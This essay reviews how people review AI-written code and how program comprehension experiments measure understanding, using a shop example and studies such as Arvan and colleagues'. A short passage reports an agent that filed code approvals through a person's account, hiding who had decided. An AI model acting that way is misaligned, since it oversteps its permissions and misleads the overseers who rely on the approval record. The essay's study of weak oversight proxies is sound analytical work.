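# What human reviewers of AI-written code understand, and how that understanding is measured

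## Code review, coding agents and the idea of understanding a program

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a piece of software before the change joins the version that everyone on the project shares. The practice is widespread and fairly informal, and reviewers work through online tools at a time that suits them. According to *Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025), teams hope it will help them catch defects, find better solutions, see what others are doing and spread knowledge of the code.

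AI systems now write much of the code that people review. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described most of the company's new code as AI-generated and "approved by engineers", according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026). Readers will probably take that phrase to mean that an engineer understood the code. Whether they are right depends on what reviewers do before they approve code and on what "understood" means. Researchers have used experiments to approach the second question since at least 1979.

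### The path of one change

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders over £50, and its managers decide to include orders of exactly £50. A developer takes a copy of the shared code and, in the line that checks the order's total, replaces `total > 50` with `total >= 50`. The developer also adds a test, a short program that runs the delivery code on a chosen order and checks the answer. The developer then submits the edit as a pull request, a page on a hosting service such as GitHub that shows the lines added and removed (the change) under a title and a description of their purpose.

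Submitting a change starts automated checks, known as continuous integration, in which servers build the program and run all the project's tests. A project can refuse to merge any change that fails. A reviewer reads the change and comments on particular lines. The author answers or revises, and the tests run again, sometimes for several rounds. The reviewer can approve the change, request further changes, or comment without deciding. When Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews from their own queues, only five reviews ended in approval, while eleven ended in requests for changes and nine in comments without a decision. Once a change has the approvals it needs, someone merges it into the shared code.

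An approval records the reviewer's account, the time and a verdict on one version of the change, along with any comments the reviewer left. It doesn't record how long the reviewer looked, which files they opened or whether they ran the program. A reviewer who worked out what happens to an order of exactly £50 leaves the same entry as one who glanced at the title and saw that the tests had passed. The entry is also the same whatever the size of the change, which ranged from 2 to 34,520 lines in those 25 reviews.

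### What coding agents alter

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes itself. The shop's developer can now type a one-sentence request, and the agent will find the line, change it, write and run a test, write the description and open the pull request. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes how agents commonly do the follow-up work too on the team that builds Claude Code, a coding agent based on the AI company Anthropic's Claude models. For example, before the author returns, an agent may fix a problem that a reviewer found.

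By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude. People typed a smaller share than the remaining 20% suggests, because some of Claude's lines are not attributed to it and other programs generated some of the files. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work.

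Reviewers have always relied on the tests and the description, but both are weaker evidence when the agent that wrote the code wrote them too. Suppose the shop also issues discount vouchers, and the managers meant the total after discounts. An agent that used the total before discounts might well write a passing test based on the same assumption and a description that matches the code. A human author can make the same mistake, but that author had to think about the line to write it, and the reviewer could ask what they had in mind.

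The person who requests a change from a coding agent knows what it was meant to achieve but may not know how the code achieves it. An independent reviewer has to work out from the pull request both what the change is for and whether it succeeds. The requester is well placed to notice that the agent solved the wrong problem, but badly placed to notice that the request itself was a mistake, because the mistake was their own. When the requester is also the only approver, only one person has looked at the change, where previously two would have.

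Companies can require a second person's approval, but they need to set up the rule carefully because GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards the number a project requires. Anthropic therefore advises companies to require an owner's approval for every part of the code, to make sure that the owners are people, and to keep the owners' credentials away from agents. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) describes a firm where an agent filed approvals through a person's account. GitHub logged them as that person's, so nobody could tell from the record who had decided.

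Agents also give reviewers more to read. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These results suggest that reviewers are working harder, at least on the changes they engage with. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, however, Anthropic says its customers report that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic said this while announcing a product, an AI reviewer that looks for bugs in each pull request. The tool does not approve anything automatically (InfoQ, 2026).

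The Claude Code team has organized its own work around reviewers of this kind. Claude writes about 90% of the product, and *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the developer and blogger paddo (2026), lists the checks a change then goes through. Claude runs the tests, several agents look for bugs while others vote on what they find, a separate pass looks for security problems, and a classifier sorts the change by risk to decide how much human approval it needs, which can be none. The team says it aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing incidents or reverts (merged changes that the team later undoes), according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). The programmer Willison says people still review critical changes manually.

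The arrangement is going well by the team's own measures. Paddo reports that between June and September 2026 the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. But a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, and the revert rate reflects the whole chain of checks, so it is a weak measure of what the human reviewers understood. The team does not expect them to understand everything. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) takes its headline from the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

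### Understanding as a mental model

In research on programming, comprehending code means building a mental model, an internal picture of what the code does, how it does it and why. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, observed that hardly any experiment had defined comprehension, and formally defined it as a person's "intentional act and degree of accomplishment" in inferring what source code means. On this definition, comprehension comes in degrees, and how much a reader needs depends on their goal. Someone looking for a bug builds a different model from someone learning the code in detail, and a complete model is not always worth having.

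Wyrich separates three things a reader may infer: what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. In the shop's case, a reviewer could correctly conclude that the code compares the undiscounted total with 50 and still not know that the managers' rule concerns the discounted total. Stanley Letovsky, whose work in the 1980s Wyrich summarises, drew up a similar list after recording six professional developers who thought aloud while adding a feature to a program. He held that a mental model should contain the program's goals, its actions and data, and an explanation of how the actions serve the goals. A reviewer needs that explanation to say that a particular line carries out a particular rule.

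Most of the theory about how readers build these models dates from the same period. Ruven Brooks described what researchers now call top-down reading in a 1978 essay and more fully in 1983. The reader starts with a guess about the program's purpose, looks in the code for signs of it, which Brooks called beacons, and refines or replaces the guess until it fits. A reviewer who sees the title "Free delivery at exactly £50" will expect a comparison with 50 somewhere, and a function named `delivery_charge` is a beacon that shows where to look.

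Bottom-up reading starts with the statements and works towards their purpose. Ben Shneiderman and Richard Mayer proposed in 1979 that programmers recognise what a small group of statements does, remember it as one chunk, and join chunks into larger ones until they understand the whole program. The same reviewer, ignoring the title, might read a few lines that add up prices, then a comparison, then a line that sets the charge to zero, and conclude that this code decides who pays for delivery.

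Nancy Pennington gave the bottom-up account some experimental support in 1987. She distinguished a program model, the order in which the steps run, from a situation model, which covers how data moves through the program and what goals the program serves. The expert programmers she studied formed the program model first. Letovsky's developers worked in both directions, and he called the reader an "opportunistic processor" who uses whichever cues turn up. Later work on reviewers has built on Letovsky's account, because a reviewer has a description to start from as well as code to read.

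When an agent writes a change, the same system may also write the description that prompts the reader's first guess about the code. Top-down reading still works, but finding that the code matches the guess is weaker evidence that the code does what the managers wanted. Bottom-up reading relies less on the description, but it is slower.

How much of a program developers read matters, as well as the direction they work in. Littman and colleagues, also covered in Wyrich's history, found that some developers systematically followed the data through a program while others read only the parts their task seemed to require. The selective readers could learn what the components did without learning how they affected one another when the program ran, and the systematic readers were more successful at modifying the program. A pull request tends to encourage selective reading because it shows the changed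 lines and little of the surrounding code.

### Tasks, measures and proxies

Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so experimenters give people something to do with code (the comprehension task) and record something about how they do it (the comprehension measure). The task and measure together serve as a proxy for comprehension.

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) illustrates this with a study by Hofmeister and colleagues, which timed professional C# developers as they looked for a defect in short pieces of code. The variable names were whole words, abbreviations or single letters, and developers found the defect faster with whole words. The study could instead have counted how many defects developers found, or timed them as they summarized the code. Either choice would have produced a different proxy for understanding, and possibly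 a different result.

Wyrich and colleagues collected 95 program comprehension experiments from 1979 to 2019 and found that researchers often define comprehension only by how they measure it, for instance as the number of correct answers about a function. This makes it hard to judge construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, because there is no separate definition of comprehension to compare the measurement with.

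Some studies ask people to rate their own understanding. A 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a seller of AI review tools, did this for AI-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey measured confidence, and respondents may have understood the code better or worse than they thought.

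Researchers distinguish comprehension, which is a reader's understanding of a piece of code, from comprehensibility, which is how easy the code is to understand. Hofmeister and colleagues measured comprehension by timing readers, and inferred that code with whole-word names is more comprehensible. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code has roughly caught up with human code in quality, which for the company includes whether another engineer can understand and build on it. If they are right, Claude's code has become more comprehensible, but this does not show that any given reviewer understood the change they approved. A reviewer who skims clear code may still miss what it does.

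An approval is also a proxy, because the task is to review a change, the measure is the verdict, and companies read that verdict as a sign that a person understood the code. Participants in experiments do narrower tasks, such as working out what a program will print or stating its purpose. Each task draws on a competency, which is one kind of thing a reader can do with code. When a person approves AI-written code, the approval might reflect the ability to follow an order of exactly £50 through the program, to say what the change is for, or to judge whether the code meets the managers' rule. It might also reflect none of these, if the reviewer relied on the tests.

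The choice of measure can affect both the estimate of oversight and the oversight itself. A company that counts approvals and a company that quizzes its reviewers about the £50 order could reach very different estimates of how good their oversight is, even if their reviewers read code in exactly the same way. But if the second company requires a correct answer before merging, its reviewers may start to read differently, which would change the oversight too. Something like this already happens on the Claude Code team, where the time people spend reading code depends partly on reverts and incidents.

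## What tracing, summarising and recalling code each require

A company that wanted to quiz its reviewers would have to choose what to ask them, a choice researchers have faced for about fifty years. Shneiderman (1977), in *Measuring computer program quality and comprehension*, listed several tasks: debugging a program, modifying it, simulating its execution by hand and answering questions about it. These tasks make different demands, and a reader can do well on several while missing an important fault.

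A Python function of two lines is enough to show this:

```python
def last_n(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

The online shop might use `last_n` to show customers their latest orders. In Python, square brackets after the name of a list pick out part of that list. A negative number counts back from the end, and a colon with nothing after it means "from here onwards". Suppose `orders` holds a customer's orders from January, February, March and April, oldest first. Then `last_n(orders, 2)` starts two places from the end and returns the March and April orders.

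When `n` is 0, the function should return an empty list, but it returns every item. Minus zero equals zero, and Python numbers the first item of a list 0, so the function starts at January. A customer who asked the shop to display no past orders would see all of them.

Wyrich and colleagues sorted the tasks in the 95 experiments they collected. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) extended the counts to papers published by 25 March 2026. The later counts below include the earlier ones, and a study that used several tasks appears in several rows.

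| Task | What the participant produces | Studies, 1979–2019 (Wyrich and colleagues) | Studies to March 2026 (Arvan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Answers about the code | 33 | 37 |
| Predicting output | What the program will print or return | 26 | 30 |
| Summarising | A description of the code in words | 22 | 25 |
| Recalling | The text of the code, from memory | 7 | 7 |
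| Finding a bug | The location of a defect | 7 | 9 |
| Judging correctness | A verdict on whether the code is right | 1 | 1 |

### Predicting output

To predict output, participants look at some code and an input and say what the program will print or return. This requires tracing, which means working through the code step by step to find what it does on that input. The experimenter gets the right answer by running the program, and a computer can compare it with the participant's. Feitelson writes in *Considerations and Pitfalls for Reducing Threats to the Validity of Controlled Experiments* that these tasks are popular because they are easy to create and check.

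Tracing requires a reader to know what each instruction does and to keep track of values as they change, but not to know what the program is for. Feitelson points out that a person can simulate code one instruction at a time, much as the computer does, without understanding it as a whole. If an experimenter renamed the function `f` and its inputs `a` and `b`, a reader could still count two places back from the end of the list and answer "March, April" without considering why anyone would want those two items.

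Other readers reach the right answer without tracing. When a loop repeats many times, recognising what the code does can be easier than simulating it. One of Feitelson's examples is bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping adjacent items. A reader who recognises it can write down the sorted list without following the swaps. Names can make the answer even easier to reach, since a reader who sees `last_n` and the number 2 can guess the output without reading the line that computes it.

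To prevent such guesses, 15 of the 95 experiments used code chosen or altered to make participants read it line by line, for example code with comments and meaningful names removed. But participants then lack clues that reviewers normally have, so the experiment measures reading under conditions that rarely occur at work.

A correct prediction also covers only the input that the experimenter picked. A reader who gets `n` = 2 right may not know what happens at 0. Asking about 0 would separate readers who apply Python's rules from readers who trust the function's name, because those who trust the name will answer "an empty list". But only someone who has already noticed that 0 is special would think to ask about it, and in a review, the reviewer has to notice that without help.

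In an experiment that Feitelson describes, Ajami and colleagues found that mistakes cluster where code departs from a familiar pattern. Loops that counted down instead of up took readers a little longer, while loops that started or stopped at an unusual point led to more errors. One interpretation is that the time people take reflects how difficult the code is, and their errors reflect how much it surprises them. If so, `last_n` should be quick to read but easy to get wrong when called with 0, and an experimenter who recorded only time would rate it as simple.

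Feitelson suggests a variation that demands more than tracing. Participants read the code and learn the input only after the experimenter has taken the code away, so they have to answer from whatever understanding they formed. This works only if the code is too long to remember. It wouldn't work with `last_n`, which is short enough to trace from memory.

### Answering questions

Questions about the code are the most common task and the most varied. Gilmore and Green presented theirs as crimes for a detective to solve because their participants were not programmers. Arvan and colleagues collected questions that researchers had put to participants and sorted 111 of them into groups. To answer 34 of them, participants had to simulate the program, for example to give the final value of a variable. Another 30 were about the written form of the code, such as how many loops it contains, 27 were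 about the purpose of some element, and 15 were about whether one part affects another. The remaining five fitted none of these groups.

Even a function as small as `last_n` allows all of these kinds of question. A participant could say how many inputs it takes (two), what `n` stands for (the number of items wanted) and whether calling the function alters the original list (it doesn't, because Python copies the selected items into a new list). The participant could get all three right and still not know that an `n` of 0 is a problem, so a perfect score would depend on which questions were asked as much as on what the participant understood.

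Questions about the written form of code are the least demanding. *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* (Shneiderman and Mayer, 1979) separates syntactic knowledge, of how a language is written, from semantic knowledge, of what programs do. Counting the inputs of `last_n` takes only syntactic knowledge. Brain imaging studies cited by Feitelson support the distinction, because working out what code does engaged areas linked to working memory, attention and language, while tasks about syntax did not. Programmers also have little need to prove their syntax to one another, since the computer checks it. Arvan and colleagues found that scores on syntax questions had almost no relation, or even an inverse one, to professional engineers' judgements of which code was hard to understand.

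Experimenters usually mark answers against a key. Multiple choice makes this simple, but it also lets people work out the answer from the options. Sharif and Maletic tested whether people remembered a variable's name by offering "fill pathname", "full mathname", "full pathname" and "full pathnum". Feitelson notes that only "full pathname" makes sense as a variable name, so a participant could choose it without seeing the code.

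A question can also narrow what people read. Koenemann and Robertson (1991) watched expert programmers modify a complex program and found that they tried to understand only the parts they thought relevant to the task. Participants who know the question in advance can likewise search for the answer instead of reading the program. Their score then measures whether they can find a particular fact, which is useful to a reviewer but is a different skill from noticing a problem nobody has mentioned.

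### Summarising

Summarising code requires readers to work out what its steps achieve together and state that purpose in their own words. Some experimenters ask for a sentence or two, and others ask for a function name or a comment to go above the function. Feitelson gives the example of a program that tries dividing a number by every smaller number. Saying that the program loops through the smaller numbers and checks for remainders is precise but only describes the steps. A reader who has understood the program says that it checks whether the number is prime.

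People have to grade summaries, because a computer can't run a summary and compare the result. Feitelson recommends that graders prepare a key before they see any answers. In a 1983 experiment, Miara and colleagues used a program that counted how often each word occurred in a text. Participants earned a third of the marks for each of three points: that the program counted occurrences, that it printed each distinct word, and that it printed the count beside the word. At least two people should apply the key independently, with an agreed way to settle disputes, and the researchers should report how often the graders disagreed.

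Even a careful key requires deciding which details matter. Almost any grader would give "Returns the last n items" full marks for `last_n`, though it is false when `n` is 0. "Returns the part of the list that starts at position minus n" is true for every whole number, including 0, but a grader who followed the prime-number example would mark it down for describing the steps. The better summary here is less accurate, partly because summaries are useful for leaving things out. A grader could insist on a mention of 0, but would then be testing whether people had traced an unusual input.

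Some researchers have tried to record what kind of information people include in a summary of a program, as well as whether it is correct. *Toward Authentic Measures of Program Comprehension* (Good and Brna, 2003) presents a scheme for analysing free-form summaries written by students learning to program. Graders divide a summary into segments and classify each one twice, by the type of information it contains and by how it describes the program's objects. Two graders can reasonably classify the same phrase differently, so *An Inter-Rater Reliability Analysis of Good's Program Summary Analysis Scheme* (Byckling, Kuittinen and colleagues, 2004) analyses where three people differed when they applied the scheme.

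Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) still ran into this problem in *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research*. They wrote out acceptable answers in advance for their longer free-text tasks, but participants gave reasonable answers they had not foreseen, and three of the four researchers ended up reviewing the responses.

Summarising is also the easiest of these tasks to pass by copying. Programmers write function names and header comments so that others can learn what a function does without reading its code. A participant can reword `last_n` as "returns the last n items", and a reviewer could similarly reword the description that a coding agent supplied with its pull request. The summary would sound right, but it would only be evidence that the reviewer had read the description.

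### Recalling

In a recall experiment, participants study some code, then write down as much of it as they can from memory. The method suits programs of up to about 20 or 30 lines. Some experimenters have counted the statements or names participants recalled, while others have judged by hand whether the recalled program would do the same thing as the original.

The case for using recall to measure understanding comes from chess. Simon and Chase showed that expert players easily memorised positions from meaningful games but were not good at memorising pieces placed at random. The experts seem to remember each familiar group of pieces as one chunk. If programmers read code in chunks too, good recall is a sign that they have found meaningful groups in it.

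McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* (1981) with 53 people and a 31-line ALGOL W program. At each level of skill, half the participants saw the program in working order and half saw the same lines shuffled. In each of five trials, they studied the program for two minutes and then had three minutes to write it down from memory. A line counted only if the participant reproduced it word for word and in the right order relative to the others.

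Experts recalled significantly more of the working program than beginners did, but not significantly more of the shuffled one. Recall of individual lines suggests that the experts' advantage came from understanding the program. On the fifth attempt at the working program, all of the experts and 83% of the intermediates, who had just finished their first course in the language, wrote down the line that opens the loop for reading in data. None of the beginners did. Most people at every level remembered the word BEGIN at the top, which they could do without understanding the program.

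In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues had 22 people memorise 21 of the language's keywords and recall them repeatedly, and noted which words each person kept together. Experts grouped the words by their role in programs. Some beginners grouped them by first letter or length, and one appears to have made up a story, with sequences such as "TRUE IS REAL THEN FALSE". Everyone had learned the full list before the recording began, so the groupings show a difference in how people organised what they knew.

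The famous result on whole programs comes from an experiment with only six experts, three for each version. A later study by de Groot, *What's in a chunk?*, did not reproduce it. In an online test, 67 people tried to recall a short Java method shown either in order or shuffled, and neither expertise nor shuffling had a significant effect on how much they remembered.

This evidence against chunking is weaker than it first appears. Participants rated their own skill, and only four of the 67 were novices. The scoring program also counted spelling mistakes as failures of memory. Most importantly, participants had only one attempt, whereas in the 1981 experiment the gap between experts and beginners widened over five attempts. De Groot also noticed that some people who had seen the shuffled version wrote the lines back in a more sensible order, as one would expect if readers look for meaning even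 in shuffled code.

Even if experts recall code in chunks, someone who recalls a piece of code hasn't necessarily understood it. In an early experiment that Feitelson describes, people who recalled a program better were also better at modifying it. But Di Persio, Isbister and Shneiderman (1980), in *An experiment using memorization/reconstruction as a measure of programmer ability*, proposed recall as a test of the programmer's ability, and a skilled programmer may be good at both recalling and modifying code. People can also memorise short code by rote, and an unfamiliar style can stop them from reproducing code they understand.

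Almost anybody could recall both lines of `last_n` exactly. An experienced Python programmer would probably store `items[-n:]` as one chunk meaning "the last n". That makes the line easy to remember, but it may also make the programmer less likely to check what happens when `n` is 0. Someone who remembered the meaning but not the text might write `items[len(items) - n:]`. A strict grader would mark that line wrong, even though it correctly returns an empty list when `n` is 0.

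### Finding a bug

In a bug-finding task, such as the one in Hofmeister and colleagues' study of variable names, participants have to locate a defect in the code they are given. This requires them to work out what the code does and compare it with some idea of what it should do. The location they give is easy to check, and some experimenters also ask for a repair.

How much understanding it takes to find a bug depends on the bug. Feitelson observes that a reader can find some technical errors, such as the use of a variable that holds nothing, by scanning for suspicious patterns. Finding an error of meaning, such as a call to the wrong function, takes more understanding, though the rest of the code can still provide clues. Schankin and colleagues asked people to find the fault in code that should convert a name with underscores to camel case. The code called a function that made letters lowercase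 where it should have called one that made them uppercase. A reader could have become suspicious simply by noticing that the uppercase function was never called.

Bugs can also be errors of commission, where the code contains a faulty instruction, or errors of omission, where something is missing. Feitelson notes that readers can notice an omission only if they already have an idea of what the code is meant to do. The fault in `last_n` is an omission, because the function lacks a special case for 0. The expression `items[-n:]` is valid Python, and programmers use it safely wherever `n` cannot be 0.

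Participants in these experiments know that there is a bug to find. Someone who knew that `last_n` contained one would probably run out of other things to try and test 0 within a minute or so. A reviewer has to decide how long to keep looking at code that may well be fine. A missed bug is also hard to interpret, because the participant may have misunderstood the code, or may have understood it but not looked closely at the line in question.

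### Judging correctness

Of these tasks, deciding whether code meets its requirements is the closest to a reviewer's decision and the rarest in the table. Only one of the 95 experiments included it, alongside ordinary questions and self-ratings, and Arvan and colleagues found no further example in the papers up to March 2026. Their counts cover only studies that set out to measure comprehension, so they omit code review experiments with other aims. Within the studies counted, researchers have mostly measured what reviewers do before reaching a verdict, rather than the verdict itself.

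To judge whether code is correct, a participant needs the code and a statement of what it is for. Suppose the shop's managers want customers to see their newest order first. The call `last_n(orders, 2)` should then return April followed by March, but it returns March followed by April. A reader who traces the function perfectly will predict "March, April", but has no reason to think this order is wrong without knowing the requirement. Tracing more inputs won't help, because it only shows what the function does.

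The problem at 0 is easier to catch because it conflicts with the function's name. A careful reader who knows nothing about the shop can see that "last 0 items" ought to mean none, and that the code returns every item. To catch the other fault, a reader must also know what the managers asked for. Reviewers often have to work out the requirement for themselves, so an experimenter who supplies it along with the code has done part of their job.

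A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is easy to score, but a participant who hasn't read the code has an even chance of being right about any one piece, and someone who rejects everything will catch every fault. A fair test therefore includes sound code as well as faulty code, and records both the detection rate (the share of faulty changes that a reviewer catches) and the false alarm rate (the share of sound changes that a reviewer wrongly rejects). The experimenter also has to ask for reasons, because a participant who rejects `last_n` for having too short a name has reached the right verdict without noticing either fault.

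### Three facets of comprehension

Bartl and colleagues identified the skills needed for each task in the earlier survey's catalogue and proposed grouping them into three facets of comprehension. Analytical thinking means working out what individual parts of the code do and building up from there. Abstract thinking means relating the parts to the purpose of the whole program. Critical thinking means evaluating the code, for instance for correctness, efficiency or clarity.

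They place tracing and recall under analytical thinking, summarising under abstract thinking, and debugging and assessing correctness under critical thinking. Questions can fall under any of the three, depending on what they are about. For `last_n`, analytical thinking gives "starts n places from the end", and abstract thinking gives "fetches the latest orders". A reviewer needs critical thinking to ask whether the shop would be happy with the result when `n` is 0, or with the order of the items. Bartl and colleagues cite evidence from debugging studies that people evaluate code while they are still working it out, so a reviewer can start to doubt a change before fully understanding it.

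Few tasks involve only one facet. When Bartl and colleagues designed twelve tasks of their own, they expected participants to need both analytical and abstract thinking to identify a program's output, and all three facets to detect an error. They class recall as analytical because it directs attention to individual statements. But if the chunking account is right, experts recall code well because they recognise larger patterns in it, which is closer to abstract thinking.

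The facets come from an analysis of tasks, and Bartl and colleagues say they have not tried to validate them as psychological constructs. Nobody has shown that the facets correspond to three separate mental abilities, or that a person who is strong in one may be weak in another. A task also may not draw on the facet it was meant for. When Bartl and colleagues tried out their twelve tasks, many that they had designed to draw on several facets drew mostly on the analytical one.

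## Whether different comprehension measures agree

The three facets are a theory about what tasks demand, and one way to test it is to compare results from different tasks. Two measures can agree on which code is harder to understand, for example if the functions people trace most slowly are also the ones they summarise worst. They can also agree on which readers understand code better, if people who trace well also summarise well. Researchers have mostly looked for agreement about code, but a company that wants to know which of its reviewers understood a change needs agreement about readers.

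### A trial of twelve tasks

Bartl and colleagues tried out their twelve tasks on 34 participants. They designed the tasks for graduate students who knew basic Python, and based them on five pieces of code that used loops, conditions and simple algorithms. Most tasks had a fixed set of possible answers. In some, participants also explained their choice to show how they had reached it. Participants gave feedback on the tasks afterwards.

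One task showed a loop with uninformative variable names. Participants could trace it step by step or recognise the pattern, and Bartl and colleagues wanted to see some of both. But in their explanations, participants worked through individual elements and often confused the loop's counter with the list item at that position. Two other tasks asked participants to criticise some code and then improve it. These did get participants to evaluate the code, but many suggested their improvements while criticising it, so the improvement task added nothing.

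Ten of the twelve tasks needed revision, many because they prompted line-by-line analysis regardless of their design. Bartl and colleagues give an example of the harm this could do. Suppose a teacher finds a way to improve students' grasp of what whole programs are for, and a researcher tests it with a task that students solve line by line. The scores don't improve, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the teaching failed, and the mistake goes unnoticed.

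The trial was small, and the evidence about what participants were doing comes from researchers' interpretations of their answers. The revised tasks went clearly better in a second run, but that run had only eight participants. Bartl and colleagues didn't test whether scores on the tasks were correlated, because they saw little point in checking a measurement's consistency before knowing what it measures. Still, the trial is a good reason to distrust any argument that two tasks must test different things because they look different.

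### Eight methods in order of difficulty

Arvan and colleagues made the most thorough recent comparison of comprehension measures, checking them against the agreed opinion of experienced engineers.

The researchers picked eight methods (functions that belong to a class) from popular open-source Java projects. Each had 18 to 22 lines and used only Java's standard types, so that nobody needed to know the project it came from. One method checks whether a project name is valid, and another, `atan2`, calculates an angle from a pair of coordinates. The researchers removed the comments that explained each method's purpose but kept the original names.

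Five engineers then ranked the eight methods from easiest to hardest to understand using the Delphi technique, which seeks agreement among experts without letting the most senior one decide. In the first round, they worked alone, describing what each method did and how hard it was to understand, then ranking the methods and justifying the order. In the second, they saw anonymous summaries of one another's reasons and could revise their rankings. In the third, they held an anonymous discussion on a web forum and could revise their rankings again. All five engineers agreed on the order of 13 of the 28 possible pairs of methods after the first round and 21 after the third.

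Next, 44 computer science undergraduates, with an average of about three years of Java experience, read the same methods. For each method, they described what it did, worked out what it would return for a given input, answered a question about its syntax and rated its difficulty. The questions came in random order, and the code stayed on the screen. Arvan and colleagues calculated 14 proxies from the times, answers and ratings. They averaged each proxy over the students, used the averages to rank the eight methods, and compared each ranking with the engineers'.

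They made the comparison with Kendall's tau, which is a score for how similar two rankings are. For every pair of items, one checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order and D pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

For example, one engineer ended with the order 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, 7, 8, 6, and another with 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 3, 6, 8. They disagree about the order of methods 4 and 5, 3 and 7, and 6 and 8. They agree on the other 25 pairs, so tau is (25 − 3) / 28, or 0.79. Identical rankings score 1, exactly opposite rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. Arvan and colleagues used a version called tau-b, which adjusts for ties.

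| Proxy, averaged over the students | Agreement with the engineers (tau) |
|---|---|
| Time to predict output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict output, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to summarise | 0.71 |
| Self-ratings (two scales) | 0.64 and 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a syntax question | −0.21 |
| Correctness on a syntax question | −0.37 |

The best proxy was the time students took to predict output, which ranked 26 of the 28 pairs the same way the engineers did. The correctness of their predictions was a weaker proxy than time, but still among the better ones. Correctness was also weaker than time for summaries, and Arvan and colleagues count graded summaries among the proxies that matched the engineers poorly.

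Part of the problem with summaries may be how they were graded. Two researchers graded each summary on a five-point scale, after the whole team had practised on a shared sample. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the variation in the grades came from the graders.

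The negative results for syntax mean that students tended to be slightly faster and more accurate on syntax questions about the methods that the engineers found harder. This is plausible because the questions concerned small details, such as where a condition appears, which can be easy to spot even in a method that is hard to understand. The results do not show that students reliably do better on syntax questions about harder methods, because a random ordering of eight methods would score −0.21 or lower more than a quarter of the time.

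A random order would score 0.86 or higher less than once in a thousand tries, so that result is very unlikely to be luck. A random order would score 0.50 or higher about once in 18 tries, so a score of 0.50 is weak evidence when there are 14 proxies to try.

The exact order of the better proxies is also sensitive to small changes in the engineers' combined ranking. Two engineers put method 4 above method 5, two put 5 above 4, and one called them equal. The combined ranking has 5 above 4. If they were swapped, the score of any proxy that doesn't tie them would change by 0.07, which is also the gap between the best two proxies (0.86 and 0.79). The broad pattern held when Arvan and colleagues combined the engineers' opinions in several other ways, and when they used each engineer's ranking alone. Timed questions about behaviour stayed near the top and syntax questions at the bottom.

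A harder problem is that each method had only one output question. The difficulty of predicting output depends on the input as well as the code. For `last_n`, nearly everyone would answer quickly with an `n` of 2, but many people would get it wrong with an `n` of 0. An input to `atan2` can likewise lead through a simple branch or an awkward one. Another set of eight inputs might have given a different tau, and the study can't show how different.

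The engineers' opinions may also be biased towards time, because an engineer who spent a long while working out a method would naturally call it difficult. If the engineers judged this way, the study compared students' times with something close to engineers' times, which gave time an advantage as a measure.

### Ranking code and ranking readers

Even if the 0.86 is exactly right, it is about which code is hard. It doesn't show that a person who predicts output quickly has understood the code better than someone who predicts it slowly.

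Response times can rank functions by difficulty without showing which reviewer understood more. Suppose one reviewer predicts the output of four functions in 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds and gets all four right, while another takes 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds and gets two wrong. Both reviewers' times put the functions in the same order of difficulty, but comparing the reviewers by time would wrongly suggest that the second understood more.

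*Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) reviews two studies by Scalabrino and colleagues in which professional developers took longer than students to understand the code but performed better. The professionals were presumably more careful, or knew there was more to check.

Arvan and colleagues' own data suggest the same. To check whether students' backgrounds had distorted the results, they tested whether five background measures, such as years of Java and knowledge of the relevant mathematics, predicted times and correct answers. Of the 50 such tests in their tables, five found a significant relationship, all with whether students got output questions or summaries right. None of the 35 tests on time did. For example, students who considered themselves better programmers than their classmates got more output questions and more summaries right.

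The time students took was the best guide to how difficult the code was, but their answers were the better guide to which students were strong programmers. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the background measures were students' opinions of themselves and the estimates for time are too imprecise to rule out a real effect. Still, it would be unwise to rank people using the proxy that ranks code best.

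Readers may also get faster at answering questions without understanding code any better. Students answered output questions about seven seconds faster with each new method they saw, and their accuracy did not fall significantly. Arvan and colleagues think the students were getting used to the format. This had little effect on the ranking of the methods, because each student saw them in a different random order. But a company that timed its reviewers on a regular quiz could easily mistake the same speedup for better understanding.

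Individual students' results matched the engineers' ranking less closely than the average of 44 students did, and they varied a good deal from student to student. Averaging removes these individual differences, which helps when studying code but not when trying to find out what a particular reviewer understood.

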